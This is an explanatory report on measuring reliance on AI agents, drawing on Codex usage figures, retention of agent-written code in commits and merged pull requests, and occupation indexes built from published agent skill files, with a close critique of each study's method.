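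Merged code is better evidence of reliance than most of the data from Copilot or Comet, because merging code into a shared project puts it to use. Anthropic also shows signs of dependence. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring as agents worked more hours, and that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Some people may have adopted the tools because they had more to do, and a fast-growing company may change whom it hires for other reasons. Still, Anthropic's staff very probably rely on Claude, and losing it would disrupt their work, though neither the 90% nor the 26% measures how much.

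Outside checks have been only partly public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data. The next time Claude is unavailable for a day, they could use that access to record which projects stop, slow down or carry on as usual.

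## OpenAI's Codex: how much work users hand over and how much of it is kept

Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, began in April 2025 as a command-line coding agent. People now also use it to write documents, analyse data and draft messages. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) use Codex records to argue that people are moving from asking AI for advice to handing it work, and that the tasks are getting bigger. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, and The Next Web notes that every figure comes from the company that sells the product. The records also end when Codex finishes its turn, so they don't show whether anyone kept the result. That is easiest to check for code, because programmers save a history of their changes.

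### Share of users and share of tokens

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups over the 28 days to 11 June 2026: individuals on personal plans, people at organisations with business plans, and OpenAI's own staff. For each group they calculated how many active users had opened Codex, and how many of the tokens that Codex and ChatGPT generated came from Codex.

| Group | Active users who used Codex at least once | Codex's share of output tokens |
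|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Only a minority of users outside OpenAI use Codex, but it already generates more tokens than ChatGPT at work. In *From assistance to execution* (2026), OpenAI gives a similar figure of 64% for its enterprise customers and acknowledges that part of the gap arises because agents generate more text per task. For example, if a lawyer asks ChatGPT 49 questions that take 1,000 tokens each to answer, then has Codex redraft one contract using 50,000 tokens, Codex has handled one of her 50 requests but generated just over half of her tokens. Token counts are also easy to inflate, as Amazon learned from its leaderboard.

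People also use Codex without handing over a task. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Many of the roughly 40% of Codex turns that used no external tools were probably ordinary conversation, while some ChatGPT users were delegating. Johnston and colleagues warn that tool use can overstate or understate delegation. They found that most Codex use concerned software, but this included questions about how existing code works as well as requests to write or fix it.

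The figure for OpenAI's staff needs the most caution. They can use as much AI as they like, and the company ran training sessions and feedback rounds to encourage them to use Codex. Some also build the product, so part of their use is presumably testing. Johnston and colleagues present the staff's use as a glimpse of what might happen with few obstacles, not as typical of workers.

Outsiders would find the comparison hard to repeat now. Codex alone had more than five million weekly users in early June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In July, OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and began counting its users together with ChatGPT Work's. The Chinese technology publication 字母榜 complained in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI hadn't explained what made a user "active", or over what period. OpenAI was also resetting everyone's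 usage limits at each new milestone, which gave people a reason to experiment. By October the combined count had passed 40 million a week, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). The eightfold rise since June therefore includes both real growth and the addition of a second product's users.

### Average and pooled shares

At companies where OpenAI knew people's job titles, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their tokens on Codex. Yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens that those engineers generated. Both figures are correct, because they answer different questions:

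average share = sum of each person's Codex share ÷ number of people

pooled share = everyone's Codex tokens ÷ everyone's tokens

Suppose nine people in an office generate 1,000 tokens each without using Codex, and a tenth person generates 100,000, of which 95% are on Codex. The average share is 95% divided by ten, or 9.5%. The pooled share is 95,000 out of 109,000 tokens, or 87%. The average gives each person the same weight, but the heavy user generates most of the tokens and so almost determines the pooled share.

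| Group | Average share on Codex | Pooled share on Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at organisations | 26.8% | 88.3% |
| Legal staff at organisations | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI staff | Over 85% | 99.8% |

The average for OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The gap between Codex's share of users and its share of tokens roughly indicates how concentrated use is. If every engineer used only Codex or only ChatGPT, 26.8% of them would generate 88.3% of the tokens, and each Codex user would generate, on average, about 21 times as many as each ChatGPT user. The same calculation gives about 11 times for legal staff. These figures are only approximate because people use both products.

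The average is better for judging how far agents have spread through a profession, while the pooled share is better for planning data centres. Reporting that Codex handles 88% of engineers' AI use would be accurate about tokens, but most readers would think nearly all engineers had switched. Neither figure measures reliance, since both are based on token counts.

Growth rates can also mislead, because a group that starts with few users can grow quickly and still use Codex less than others. OpenAI reported in August that weekly Codex users in enterprise legal departments had multiplied 108-fold since February, against fivefold in engineering. A department that went from one user to 108 would have grown just as fast, and the average legal worker's share on Codex was still 1.9% in June.

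### Parallel agents, skills and running time

Johnston and colleagues also looked for signs that people had reorganised their work around Codex. People can start several agents in separate threads and leave them working at once. They can also save a skill, which is a set of instructions, sometimes with software attached, that Codex can reuse when a task comes up again.

| Measure, week to 11 June 2026 | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
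|---|---|---|---|
| Ran at least two agents at once | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Used at least one skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

At their peak for the week, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents running at once. But two agents need to overlap for only 30 seconds to count, so a person runs agents in parallel by this measure if they start a second request while waiting for the first to finish, or give the same puzzle to two agents to see which does better.

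Skills could be better evidence of routine delegation, because people have little reason to save instructions for something they will do once. The bookkeeper might write a skill that explains how her firm numbers its invoices and which clients pay in kroner. But the totals in the table also include skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, and plugins that connect it to services like Google Drive. The share of users who used any skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Much of the growth came from plugins and from custom skills that users or their companies wrote. A count of only the custom skills that someone used in at least three different months would be a much better measure of routine delegation.

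On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex that day had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to nearly three agents working around the clock. Running time is the total for all of a person's agents and includes pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as when an agent waits for a test to finish. It excludes non-interactive use, as does Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions.

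OpenAI makes a similar comparison between companies. In June, the top tenth of its enterprise customers generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical customers did, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI calls this a proxy for depth of use. But it ranks the companies again each month, so the top tenth in June may include different companies than in January. A company that runs one very large job could be in the top tenth that month and not the next.

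### Requests worth a day of human work

Johnston and colleagues estimated how much work users handed over, which a count of tokens or hours doesn't show. They had GPT-5 mini, a small AI model, read the requests of a random 0.1% of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. For each task, the model estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI.

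| Users with at least one request estimated to need | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour or more of human work | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more of human work | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The study's most striking result is the rise, from 2.1% to 25.6%, in the share of people who in a given month made at least one request large enough to replace a day's work. This doesn't mean that a quarter of all requests were that large.

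The more requests someone makes, the more likely they are to make at least one large request. If a fraction *p* of requests are large, the chance of making at least one in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% of requests are large, that chance is about 10% for someone who makes 10 requests a month and about 40% for someone who makes 50. The share of users with at least one large request would therefore be about four times as high in a group of the heavier users, even though their tasks are no bigger on average.

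Growing volume probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If all users were alike, going from 2.1% to 25.6% would take about 14 times as many very large requests per person. If people had reached that by making more requests of the same kinds as before, requests worth an hour or more would also have multiplied by 14, but the rise from 35.4% to 70.2% implies that they less than tripled. The share of very large requests therefore probably increased, perhaps about fivefold. This estimate is rough because users differ a great deal. Some people open Codex once a month and may never ask for anything big, which holds down the one-hour figure however much the others use it.

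Errors by the model have a similar effect. Suppose it wrongly estimates that one small request in 200 would take eight hours. Someone who makes 10 small requests then has a 5% chance of being counted as a person who delegates a day's work, and someone who makes 50 has a 22% chance, because each request is another opportunity for error.

Johnston and colleagues checked the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty ratings. The model can therefore distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish a six-hour task from a nine-hour one, or estimate how long a lawyer needs to review a lease. OpenAI's post describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact", which seems right.

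Even a perfect estimate would describe the request and not what came of it. A man with a free Sunday can ask Codex for a complete multiplayer video game, look at the half-working result and close the laptop. He has made a request worth weeks of human work, and he counts for May. (The estimates of time saved by Perplexity's Computer had the same trouble with work that nobody would otherwise have done.)

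The first request in a conversation is more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues suggest that people hand over the broadest piece first and then refine it. That is plausible for many conversations, but the same pattern would appear if people asked for too much, got something unusable and settled for a smaller piece.

### How much agent code people commit

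Commits record the changes that programmers keep. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) matches commits with the conversations that led to them. The data come from developers who installed Entire, a tool that logs sessions with coding agents, and agreed to publish the logs. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in 707 public repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code and the rest used Codex and other agents, so the results describe coding agents in general more than Codex.

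The researchers replayed each edit an agent made, in order, and labelled every line as either the agent's or already there. Then they checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit. They could do this cleanly for just under half of the sessions, because some commits draw on several sessions and some sessions lead to several commits. They report two rates:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

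survival rate = agent's lines in the commit ÷ agent's lines left when it finished

If an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 10 of them itself and the developer commits 60 of the remaining 90, its coding efficiency is 60% and its survival rate is 67%. In the real data, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. The biggest loss came from developers, who deleted about 30% of the agents' code before committing. Baumann and colleagues inspected 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

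This is much better evidence that people use what agents produce than a token count is. The other 40% wasn't necessarily wasted. A developer might ask for three versions of a settings page and commit one. She keeps a third of the lines, but she may have needed to compare all three versions to choose.

People probably keep less than 59.4% of the lines agents write, because the data miss many failures. If a developer abandons everything the agent wrote in a session, there is no commit, and the log never reaches the public repository. If abandoned sessions contained a fifth of all the lines agents wrote, the share kept would be 47.5%. Nobody knows how many such sessions there are, and they may well include most trial use.

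The figure also depends on who is in the sample. In the first data release, in April, coding efficiency was 44.3%. By September the number of repositories had more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%. Agents may have improved in those five months, but the change in developers and the agents they used could also account for much of the rise. Entire's own repository still supplies about 16% of the sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another logging tool, SpecStory, and comparing the two sources could show whether Entire's users are unusual.

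Keeping a high share of an agent's code isn't always a good sign. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote part of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents may have done better work or the developers may have checked it less carefully. Some evidence supports the second explanation. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, and 0.15 in commits that people and agents wrote together. However, a third of the scanner's findings concerned one issue in how projects load outside build tools, and people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects.

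Vibe coding also used about three times as many tokens per committed line as joint work, so counting tokens gives it more weight than counting committed lines would.

### How often people correct the agent

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to the 5% that Anthropic found among its newer users. Much more often, they let it finish and then objected, which Baumann and colleagues call pushback. Pushback followed about 46% of prompts and includes telling the agent what it got wrong, rejecting the work and reporting that something doesn't run. Half of all turns involved an interruption or pushback.

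A fairly small AI model did the labelling here too, because reading whole conversations with a larger one cost too much. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, it was right 79% of the time about whether the user was pushing back. If it is wrong about 21% of prompts overall, the true rate of pushback could be anywhere from 25%, if every error is a false alarm, to 67%, if every error is a missed objection. The errors probably run in both directions, which would put the true rate nearer the middle, but "about half" is still a rough estimate. The label also covers users who change their minds about what they want, which is hardly the agent's fault.

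Like interruptions, pushback is ambiguous evidence of reliance, but it suggests that people have kept part of the task. Users pushed back about as often when vibe coding as when they wrote some of the code, so even those who let the agent write nearly all of it were still judging the results.

### Merged code and later changes

A commit can still be private or temporary. In shared projects, a developer or an agent usually proposes a change as a pull request, and someone decides whether to merge it into the main version. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed the code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. They left out projects without a licence, a published release or a second contributor, which removed many personal experiments.

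Before the researchers narrowed their sample to merged pull requests, it contained 4,563 from agents and 3,132 from people. Projects had merged about half of the agents' requests and about three-quarters of the people's. The rest were either rejected or still open. Having an agent attempt a fix also takes little effort, so a maintainer may request the same fix from two agents and merge the better one. Counting the pull requests agents opened, rather than those merged, would make their useful work look about twice as large.

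Rahman and colleagues then measured how much of the merged code someone later changed or deleted. They grouped Codex with Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code as supervised assistants, and treated Devin separately because its maker offers it as an autonomous engineer that takes on whole tasks.

| Who wrote the code | Lines changed by the end of 2025, counting each pull request equally | Lines changed, counting each line equally |
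|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 24.1% | 23.3% |
| Devin | 38.0% | 23.6% |
| People | 34.5% | 30.1% |

The two columns differ for the same reason as the average and pooled shares of tokens. One pull request supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines, so it dominates the result when every line counts equally. Devin's code seems to last longer than people's by that measure, but slightly less long when every pull request counts equally.

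A later change is also weak evidence that a project rejected the code. Of the commits that changed agents' code, 35.6% fixed faults and 38.3% improved or extended it, and the figures for people's code were similar. Developers often change code because they use it and want it to do more. Code can also remain unchanged for years even if nobody uses it, such as the code for an export button that an agent added and no customer ever presses.

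Very early changes are more informative, especially when someone removes the whole contribution. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that within two weeks of merging, developers had changed 8.3% of the supervised assistants' lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of people's. These small differences don't suggest that projects merge agents' code carelessly and then throw it away. But the count includes every edit, even a one-character correction. To find true reversals, researchers would need to separate the deletion of a whole feature from the repair of a single line.

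The same paper shows how easily such comparisons can go wrong. Earlier studies disagreed on whether agents' code lasts longer than people's, about as long, or less long. Rahman and colleagues therefore analysed their data in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and whether to compare code within one project. Code from supervised assistants nearly always lasted at least as long as people's. Devin's results depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than people's. Only three did once the researchers allowed for the fact that lines in one project often change together, since one person's decision to reformat can alter 10,000 lines in a single commit.

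So merged code is good evidence of two of the three marks of reliance: someone handed over at least part of a task, although people sometimes added their own commits, and a project used the result. It is much weaker evidence of the third, dependence. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code, however they counted. Those projects evidently still have people who can work on the code, so they might manage without the agent, only more slowly. A project where agents wrote the code and also made nearly all the repairs would find that harder.

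### Work that leaves no commit

Codex's user base is growing fastest among people who aren't developers, and their work rarely comes with this kind of history. OpenAI's August post says that product teams at Virgin Atlantic used ChatGPT Work to complete weeks of competitor research within hours, and that the research is shaping the airline's five-year digital strategy. That may be a very important use of an agent, but there is no equivalent of a merge to show which findings the airline adopted, or whether it would have reached the same strategy without the research.

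Some office work does leave records that show whether it was used. If the bookkeeper's agent numbers each invoice, her accounts will show whether she sent each one and whether the client paid. A company can also check whether staff sent a drafted email, filed a tax return or published a job advert. But an employer that links these records to the agent's log may end up tracking its staff more closely than they would like.

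For longer documents, a company could borrow the SWE-chat method by saving the agent's draft, comparing it with the version someone finally sent, and calculating how much of the text remained. That percentage may not reflect how much of the agent's work was kept. A lawyer who rewrites every sentence of a drafted contract may have kept its whole structure, which a line-by-line comparison would miss. Another might leave 95% of the text alone but change the most important clause.

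For advice and summaries, even this isn't possible. Suppose a manager has Codex summarise 200 customer complaints, reads the summary and cancels a product that afternoon. She has based a major decision on it, but the log shows only one short session and a file that nobody opened again. The only practical way to find out may be to ask her, preferably within a few days, what she did with the summary and what she would have done without it.

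## Agent instruction files on GitHub: evidence that a task has been set up for delegation

A manager who acts on an agent's summary leaves almost no record of using the agent, but people who want an agent to repeat a task often write instructions for it, and many publish them on GitHub. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) use these published instructions to estimate which occupations are handing work to agents. They developed the method because existing AI exposure scores don't show whether anyone has handed over a task.

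### What exposure scores measure

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. On average, about 15% of an occupation's tasks were exposed with a chatbot alone, rising to around half if the raters also counted software that someone could build around the model. Eloundou and colleagues didn't predict when people would adopt AI, so preparing invoices can count as exposed even if every bookkeeper still types them by hand.

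In 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic introduced a score called "observed exposure". It counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and people used Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight, and collaborative use, where a person works through the task with Claude, gets half. Suppose people in an occupation spend 40% of their time on invoices, which Claude's users automate, 20% on tax questions, which users work through with Claude, and 40% on phone calls, which don't appear in the records of Claude use. The occupation scores 0.4 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5.

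In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of the work counted as feasible, but Claude covered only 33%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had jobs that scored zero.

Giving more weight to automated use brings the score closer to measuring handover. But a task can pass the threshold because firms do it with Claude every day, or because thousands of people tried it on made-up examples. The score also applies to everyone in an occupation, including people who have never opened Claude.

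### Four layers of exposure

Lee and colleagues arrange these scores in layers. Capability is what AI could technically do, availability is what existing tools let people do, and observed use is what people do with AI. They add a fourth layer, delegation, for tasks that workers have committed to AI by building it into a workflow. They describe the layers as approximately nested, with each a subset of the one before it.

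Lee and colleagues argue that a prompt takes little commitment, so a chat log could reflect "casual experimentation or genuine reliance". Writing instructions for an agent requires deciding on a goal, a procedure and the tools the agent will need. They take this effort as evidence that the person chose to delegate the task.

That is a reasonable argument about intent, since the bookkeeper who writes instructions for her invoices probably expects the agent to prepare more than one batch. But instructions don't fully belong in the layer of observed use, because someone can write them and never run them. People can also delegate without an instruction file, as when a lawyer gives an agent a filing and a one-sentence request on the night of a deadline.

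### How the index works

The instructions are skills, like those that Codex users save. Each skill has a text file containing a name, a short description of what it does and when to use it, and the instructions. For *GitSkills* (2026), Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues collected 3.8 million of these files from public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Lee and colleagues filtered them in four steps.

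| Files kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| All files in the collection | 3,797,117 |
| Files whose text they could retrieve | 1,880,327 |
| Files with instructions and a description of at least 100 characters | 1,348,306 |
| Files with a description in English | 1,190,508 |
| Files about work, according to GPT-4o mini, without duplicate descriptions | 887,568 |

The first step probably removed mostly exact copies. Destefanis and colleagues stored the text of each distinct file only once and found 1,877,981 such files, almost the same number as Lee and colleagues had left.

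Lee and colleagues then compared the descriptions with 17,951 statements of what people do at work, from the same Department of Labor database that Eloundou and colleagues used. As in the study of Perplexity's Search and Computer, software turned each text into numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar every description was to every task. Values near 0 mean that the texts have little in common. Two averages turn these comparisons into a score for each of 748 occupations:

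task score = average similarity between the task and all 887,568 descriptions

occupation score = average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance to the occupation

Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. Lee and colleagues intend the scores only for comparing occupations, so 0.191 doesn't mean that programmers delegate 19% of their work.

### What Lee and colleagues found

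The index agrees more closely with scores of what AI could do than with records of what people do with it.

| Layer | Score compared with the index | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether AI could learn the occupation's tasks through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | 0.56 |
| Availability | Exposure, from Eloundou and colleagues | 0.47 |
| Observed use | Observed exposure, from Anthropic | 0.26 |

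Lee and colleagues suggest this is because writing a skill takes effort, so people only do it when they expect the agent to do the task dependably, whereas trying a chatbot takes almost no effort. There are other possible explanations. About half of all occupations score zero or close to it on Anthropic's measure, which makes them hard to rank and could weaken the correlation. Eloundou and colleagues also counted software that nobody had built yet, so their score is closer to capability than the label "availability" suggests.

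The index also differs from Frey and Osborne's well-known estimate of automation risk, which predates large language models. Lee and colleagues compared the occupations that Frey and Osborne considered at high risk with the top half of the new index. Of the occupations in at least one of these groups, 33% were in both. If each group contains half of all occupations, two unrelated rankings would also give about 33%, so the new index looks unrelated to the old estimate rather than opposed to it.

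The relationship between pay and the index depends on the education an occupation requires. With the exposure score held constant, doubling the median wage is associated with an index about 0.025 higher among occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. The index also rises with pay in occupations that require less education. But among those that require at least a master's degree, doubling the wage is associated with an index about 0.013 lower. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid experts may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may choose not to write it down to control how quickly others can automate it. Their data can't distinguish these explanations.

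Doctors and dentists may account for part of the fall. Oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists are among the 20 lowest-scoring occupations. They are well paid, need advanced degrees and do much of their work by hand. Controlling for exposure should remove some of this effect, but specialised vocabulary could still make their tasks look unlike anything on GitHub. Repeating the analysis without health occupations would show whether highly paid lawyers and economists also score low for their level of exposure.

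Lee and colleagues got similar results from about 53,000 skills in a separate collection, the Manus Skills Marketplace. Comparing the texts with a different text model also gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.91, so the findings probably don't depend on one website or one model. But both checks average the similarities in the same way, so they would share any fault in that method.

### What average similarity measures

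The averaging creates a serious problem. A task's score depends on its similarity to all 887,568 descriptions, so even a thousand skills written for exactly that task barely affect it. Consider two invented tasks:

| Task | Skills written for the task | Their similarity to it | Similarity of all other skills | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare client invoices | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.101 |
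| Coordinate projects and review documents | 0 | – | 0.15 | 0.150 |

The second task scores higher, although nobody has written a skill for it, because its general wording slightly resembles many skills. The first task would need about 55,000 closely matching skills to score as high. Averaging all the similarities gives the same result as comparing the task with the average of all the descriptions, so the index measures how close an occupation's wording is to typical skill text, not how many of its tasks people have set up for agents. This may be why industrial production managers score slightly higher than database administrators and web developers, for whom programmers have presumably written far more skills.

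Lee and colleagues could instead count the skills that closely match each task. They could also test the current method on text unrelated to delegation, such as software documentation from 2019. If that produced a similar ranking of occupations, the index would mostly reflect how people write on GitHub.

Similar wording could also explain why the index agrees with capability scores. Tasks that involve documents, data and software tend to be worded like skill descriptions, and they are also the tasks that raters think AI can do. An index that uses no skill files shows the same pattern.

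### An index of what people could delegate

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much of each task an agent available in October 2026 could carry out. Two Claude models rated 18,796 task statements from the wording alone, and the researchers used the lower rating when the models disagreed.

| Level | What the agent could do | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
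| 0 | Nothing substantial | 25.9% |
| 1 | Help step by step while a person does the task | 24.1% |
| 2 | Complete substantial parts, while a person does at least one essential step or checks the work | 47.6% |
| 3 | Complete the whole task, leaving a person only to assign it and accept the result | 2.4% |

After weighting tasks by employment in 146 countries, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that people could delegate 35.2% of working time at least partly and 2.5% fully. People can rely on agents for more than that 2.5%, because they can also depend on an agent for work they delegate only partly. The bookkeeper depends on the agent for her Friday task, which is at level 2 because she checks the totals before she sends her invoices.

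In principle, this differs from exposure. A chatbot saves little time on reconciling a bank statement with a ledger, but an agent with access to both can do the whole job. AI can speed up a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist still has to read the images and sign it. Across occupations, however, the two scores are closely correlated, at 0.93. The correlation with observed use of Claude is lower, at 0.69.

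Lee and colleagues' index also correlates more strongly with exposure than with use. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño produced the same pattern without any evidence of what people had delegated, so the pattern can't confirm that skill files measure delegation. The sizes of the two studies' correlations aren't directly comparable because the studies used different methods and groupings of occupations.

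Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño treat their index as an upper bound on delegation, because people may keep doing a task that agents can do because of cost, law or trust. This is a reasonable bound on successful delegation, but people can also hand over tasks that agents do badly, and some will rely on the results anyway.

The 35.2% ceiling is also uncertain. The figure was 35.3% from one of the two models and 51.4% from the other. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, the stricter model rated 37.6% as at least partly delegable, but 56.8% when its instructions described it as a coding agent with tools. On 300 tasks, human raters considered 45.7% at least partly delegable, compared with 36.7% in the two models' combined rating.

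### Who writes skills, and why

Even a perfect match between a skill and a task would not establish who delegated the task. A programmer can write a skill for reviewing contracts without any lawyer using it, and the index would still attribute the skill to lawyers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that technically sophisticated early adopters wrote most of the files, and that some people publish skills to show what agents can do.

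Many skills also belong to collections that people publish for others to browse. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate skills that developers kept for use in their own projects. They started with 110,090 skills from repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Removing repositories that described themselves as collections or courses left 76,921 skills, and removing those with more than 18 skills left 23,199, about a fifth of the original number. The last step may have excluded some large projects, but the repositories that Gao and colleagues inspected were mostly libraries and marketplaces. Lee and colleagues didn't filter out collections.

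Copies are harder to interpret. Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of the files they collected were exact copies of others. Someone may copy a skill to use every week, or download it in a bundle of 200 and never open it. Counting every copy would exaggerate delegation when the copies go unused. Lee and colleagues count each text once, which hides real adoption. They would count the bookkeeper's skill once even if 500 accounting firms copied it and ran it every Friday.

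Skills are weaker evidence of effort when an AI wrote them. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in 14.4% of 138,133 public skills. The true share is probably higher, because many AI-written files carry no such sign. About an eighth of all the skills were in a single repository. A person can rely on a skill that an AI wrote, but if it took only a one-sentence request to produce, it shows little more commitment than an ordinary prompt.

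The best evidence is often in private files. A bookkeeper has good reason not to publish instructions that name her clients, and a bank won't publish how its agents check payments. Lee and colleagues may therefore miss much of the routine delegation in accounting, law and medicine, and include many skills that programmers wrote for show.

### Whether agents use the skills they have

An agent may ignore an installed skill even when a user asks for a task the skill is meant for. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, explain that an agent first sees only a skill's name and description, and loads the full instructions if it judges them relevant. The agent can complete the task without the skill, but a record of its actions can show whether the skill was used. The researchers plan 20,400 trials to measure how reliably agents load relevant skills.

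Earlier tests found large differences in how often models loaded skills. *SkillsBench* (2026) supplied agents with skills written for the tasks they were set. GPT-5.5 running in Codex loaded one in 99.2% of trials, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code in 68.2%, and Kimi K2.6 in another program in 57.9%. The gap was wider in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), where agents looked for faults in financial software. GPT-5.5 loaded skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none, although both ran in the same program with the same skills. No setup used more than 27 of the 83 available skills.

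Poor descriptions may make this worse. Zhang and colleagues found that 67% of skills had faults that could make it harder for an agent to choose the right one, most often a failure to explain when to use the skill. But the effect was modest in a simple search test, where the right skill came first 82.6% of the time with a faulty description and 88.5% with a sound one.

### What edits and run counts could add

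A skill that someone keeps repairing is better evidence of delegation than one they published and left alone. Gao and colleagues found that developers had updated 58.8% of the software engineering skills in their own projects at least once after adding them. In a sample of edited skills, developers had changed about a quarter to keep up with renamed or replaced tools. People have little reason to make such changes to a skill they no longer use.

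Most edits come close together, however. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 84,200 skills with several recorded changes and found that 83.1% of edits came within a week of the previous one, and only 6.0% after more than a month. Huang and colleagues think developers adjust a skill when they first use it, then leave it alone once it works. But someone who experiments for a week and gives up would leave the same record.

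Lee and colleagues could partly address this with data they already have. Their GitHub dataset includes the dates of the first and last changes for 458,548 skills. They could recalculate the index using only skills that were changed at least three months after they were created, in repositories that aren't collections. This would still miss good skills that never needed changing.

Run counts would show whether an agent had loaded the instructions. They would be most useful if they were dated and kept separately for each skill. Fifty runs in one afternoon are probably a developer testing a skill, but one run every Friday for fifty weeks suggests that someone has handed over a weekly task. The regularity of the runs matters more than the total, since an accountant's month-end skill might run only 12 times a year.

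The records should also include times when the agent could have used the skill but didn't. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) repeated each of its test tasks five times. Agents read the general workflow skill in all five attempts at every banking task, but in all five attempts at only 86–90% of hotel tasks. Someone whose agent follows the instructions four times out of five may still have to check every result.

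Even regular use of a skill doesn't show that it helps. *Skill Following* (2026) compared results on the same programming tasks and found that agents could look up skills often without performing better. If the bookkeeper's agent would prepare the same invoices without the skill, she could delete the file with no effect on her work, even though she would lose most of Friday without the agent.

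## Experiments that compare work with and without the AI tool

The bookkeeper's logs record only the Fridays when her agent worked, so they can't show how much she depends on it. To measure dependence, researchers need to know how the same work would go without the tool. They can have a model predict this, or observe people who work without the tool by choice, because of an outage, or because an experimenter asked them to.

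### The offloading score

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate what share of the steps in a piece of work an AI tool saved. They record a person's keystrokes, mouse clicks and screenshots, and software groups these into a workflow of *n* steps, such as writing a function or testing a button. An AI model, GPT-5.2, picks out the steps that involved an AI tool. It then replaces each one with the steps an average person would need to get to the same point without AI. If the new workflow has *m* steps:

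offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose a developer builds a small web page in six steps, two of them with AI. The model replaces one AI-assisted step with four human steps and the other with three. The four unassisted steps stay the same, so *m* is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 and the score is (11 − 6) ÷ 11, or 0.45. A score near 0 means AI saved almost no steps, and a score near 1 means it saved nearly all of them.

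The offloading score covers more than the code an agent writes. If the developer has AI plan the page and then types every line herself, the count of AI-written lines is zero, but her score still includes the planning.

The comparison depends on whether the imagined steps are realistic. Padmakumar and colleagues had 20 participants each rate five replacements for steps in their own workflows. Over 85% of the replacements scored at least 3 out of 5, which the researchers count as plausible, though 3 is the neutral point on the scale. Just over 60% scored 4 or 5.

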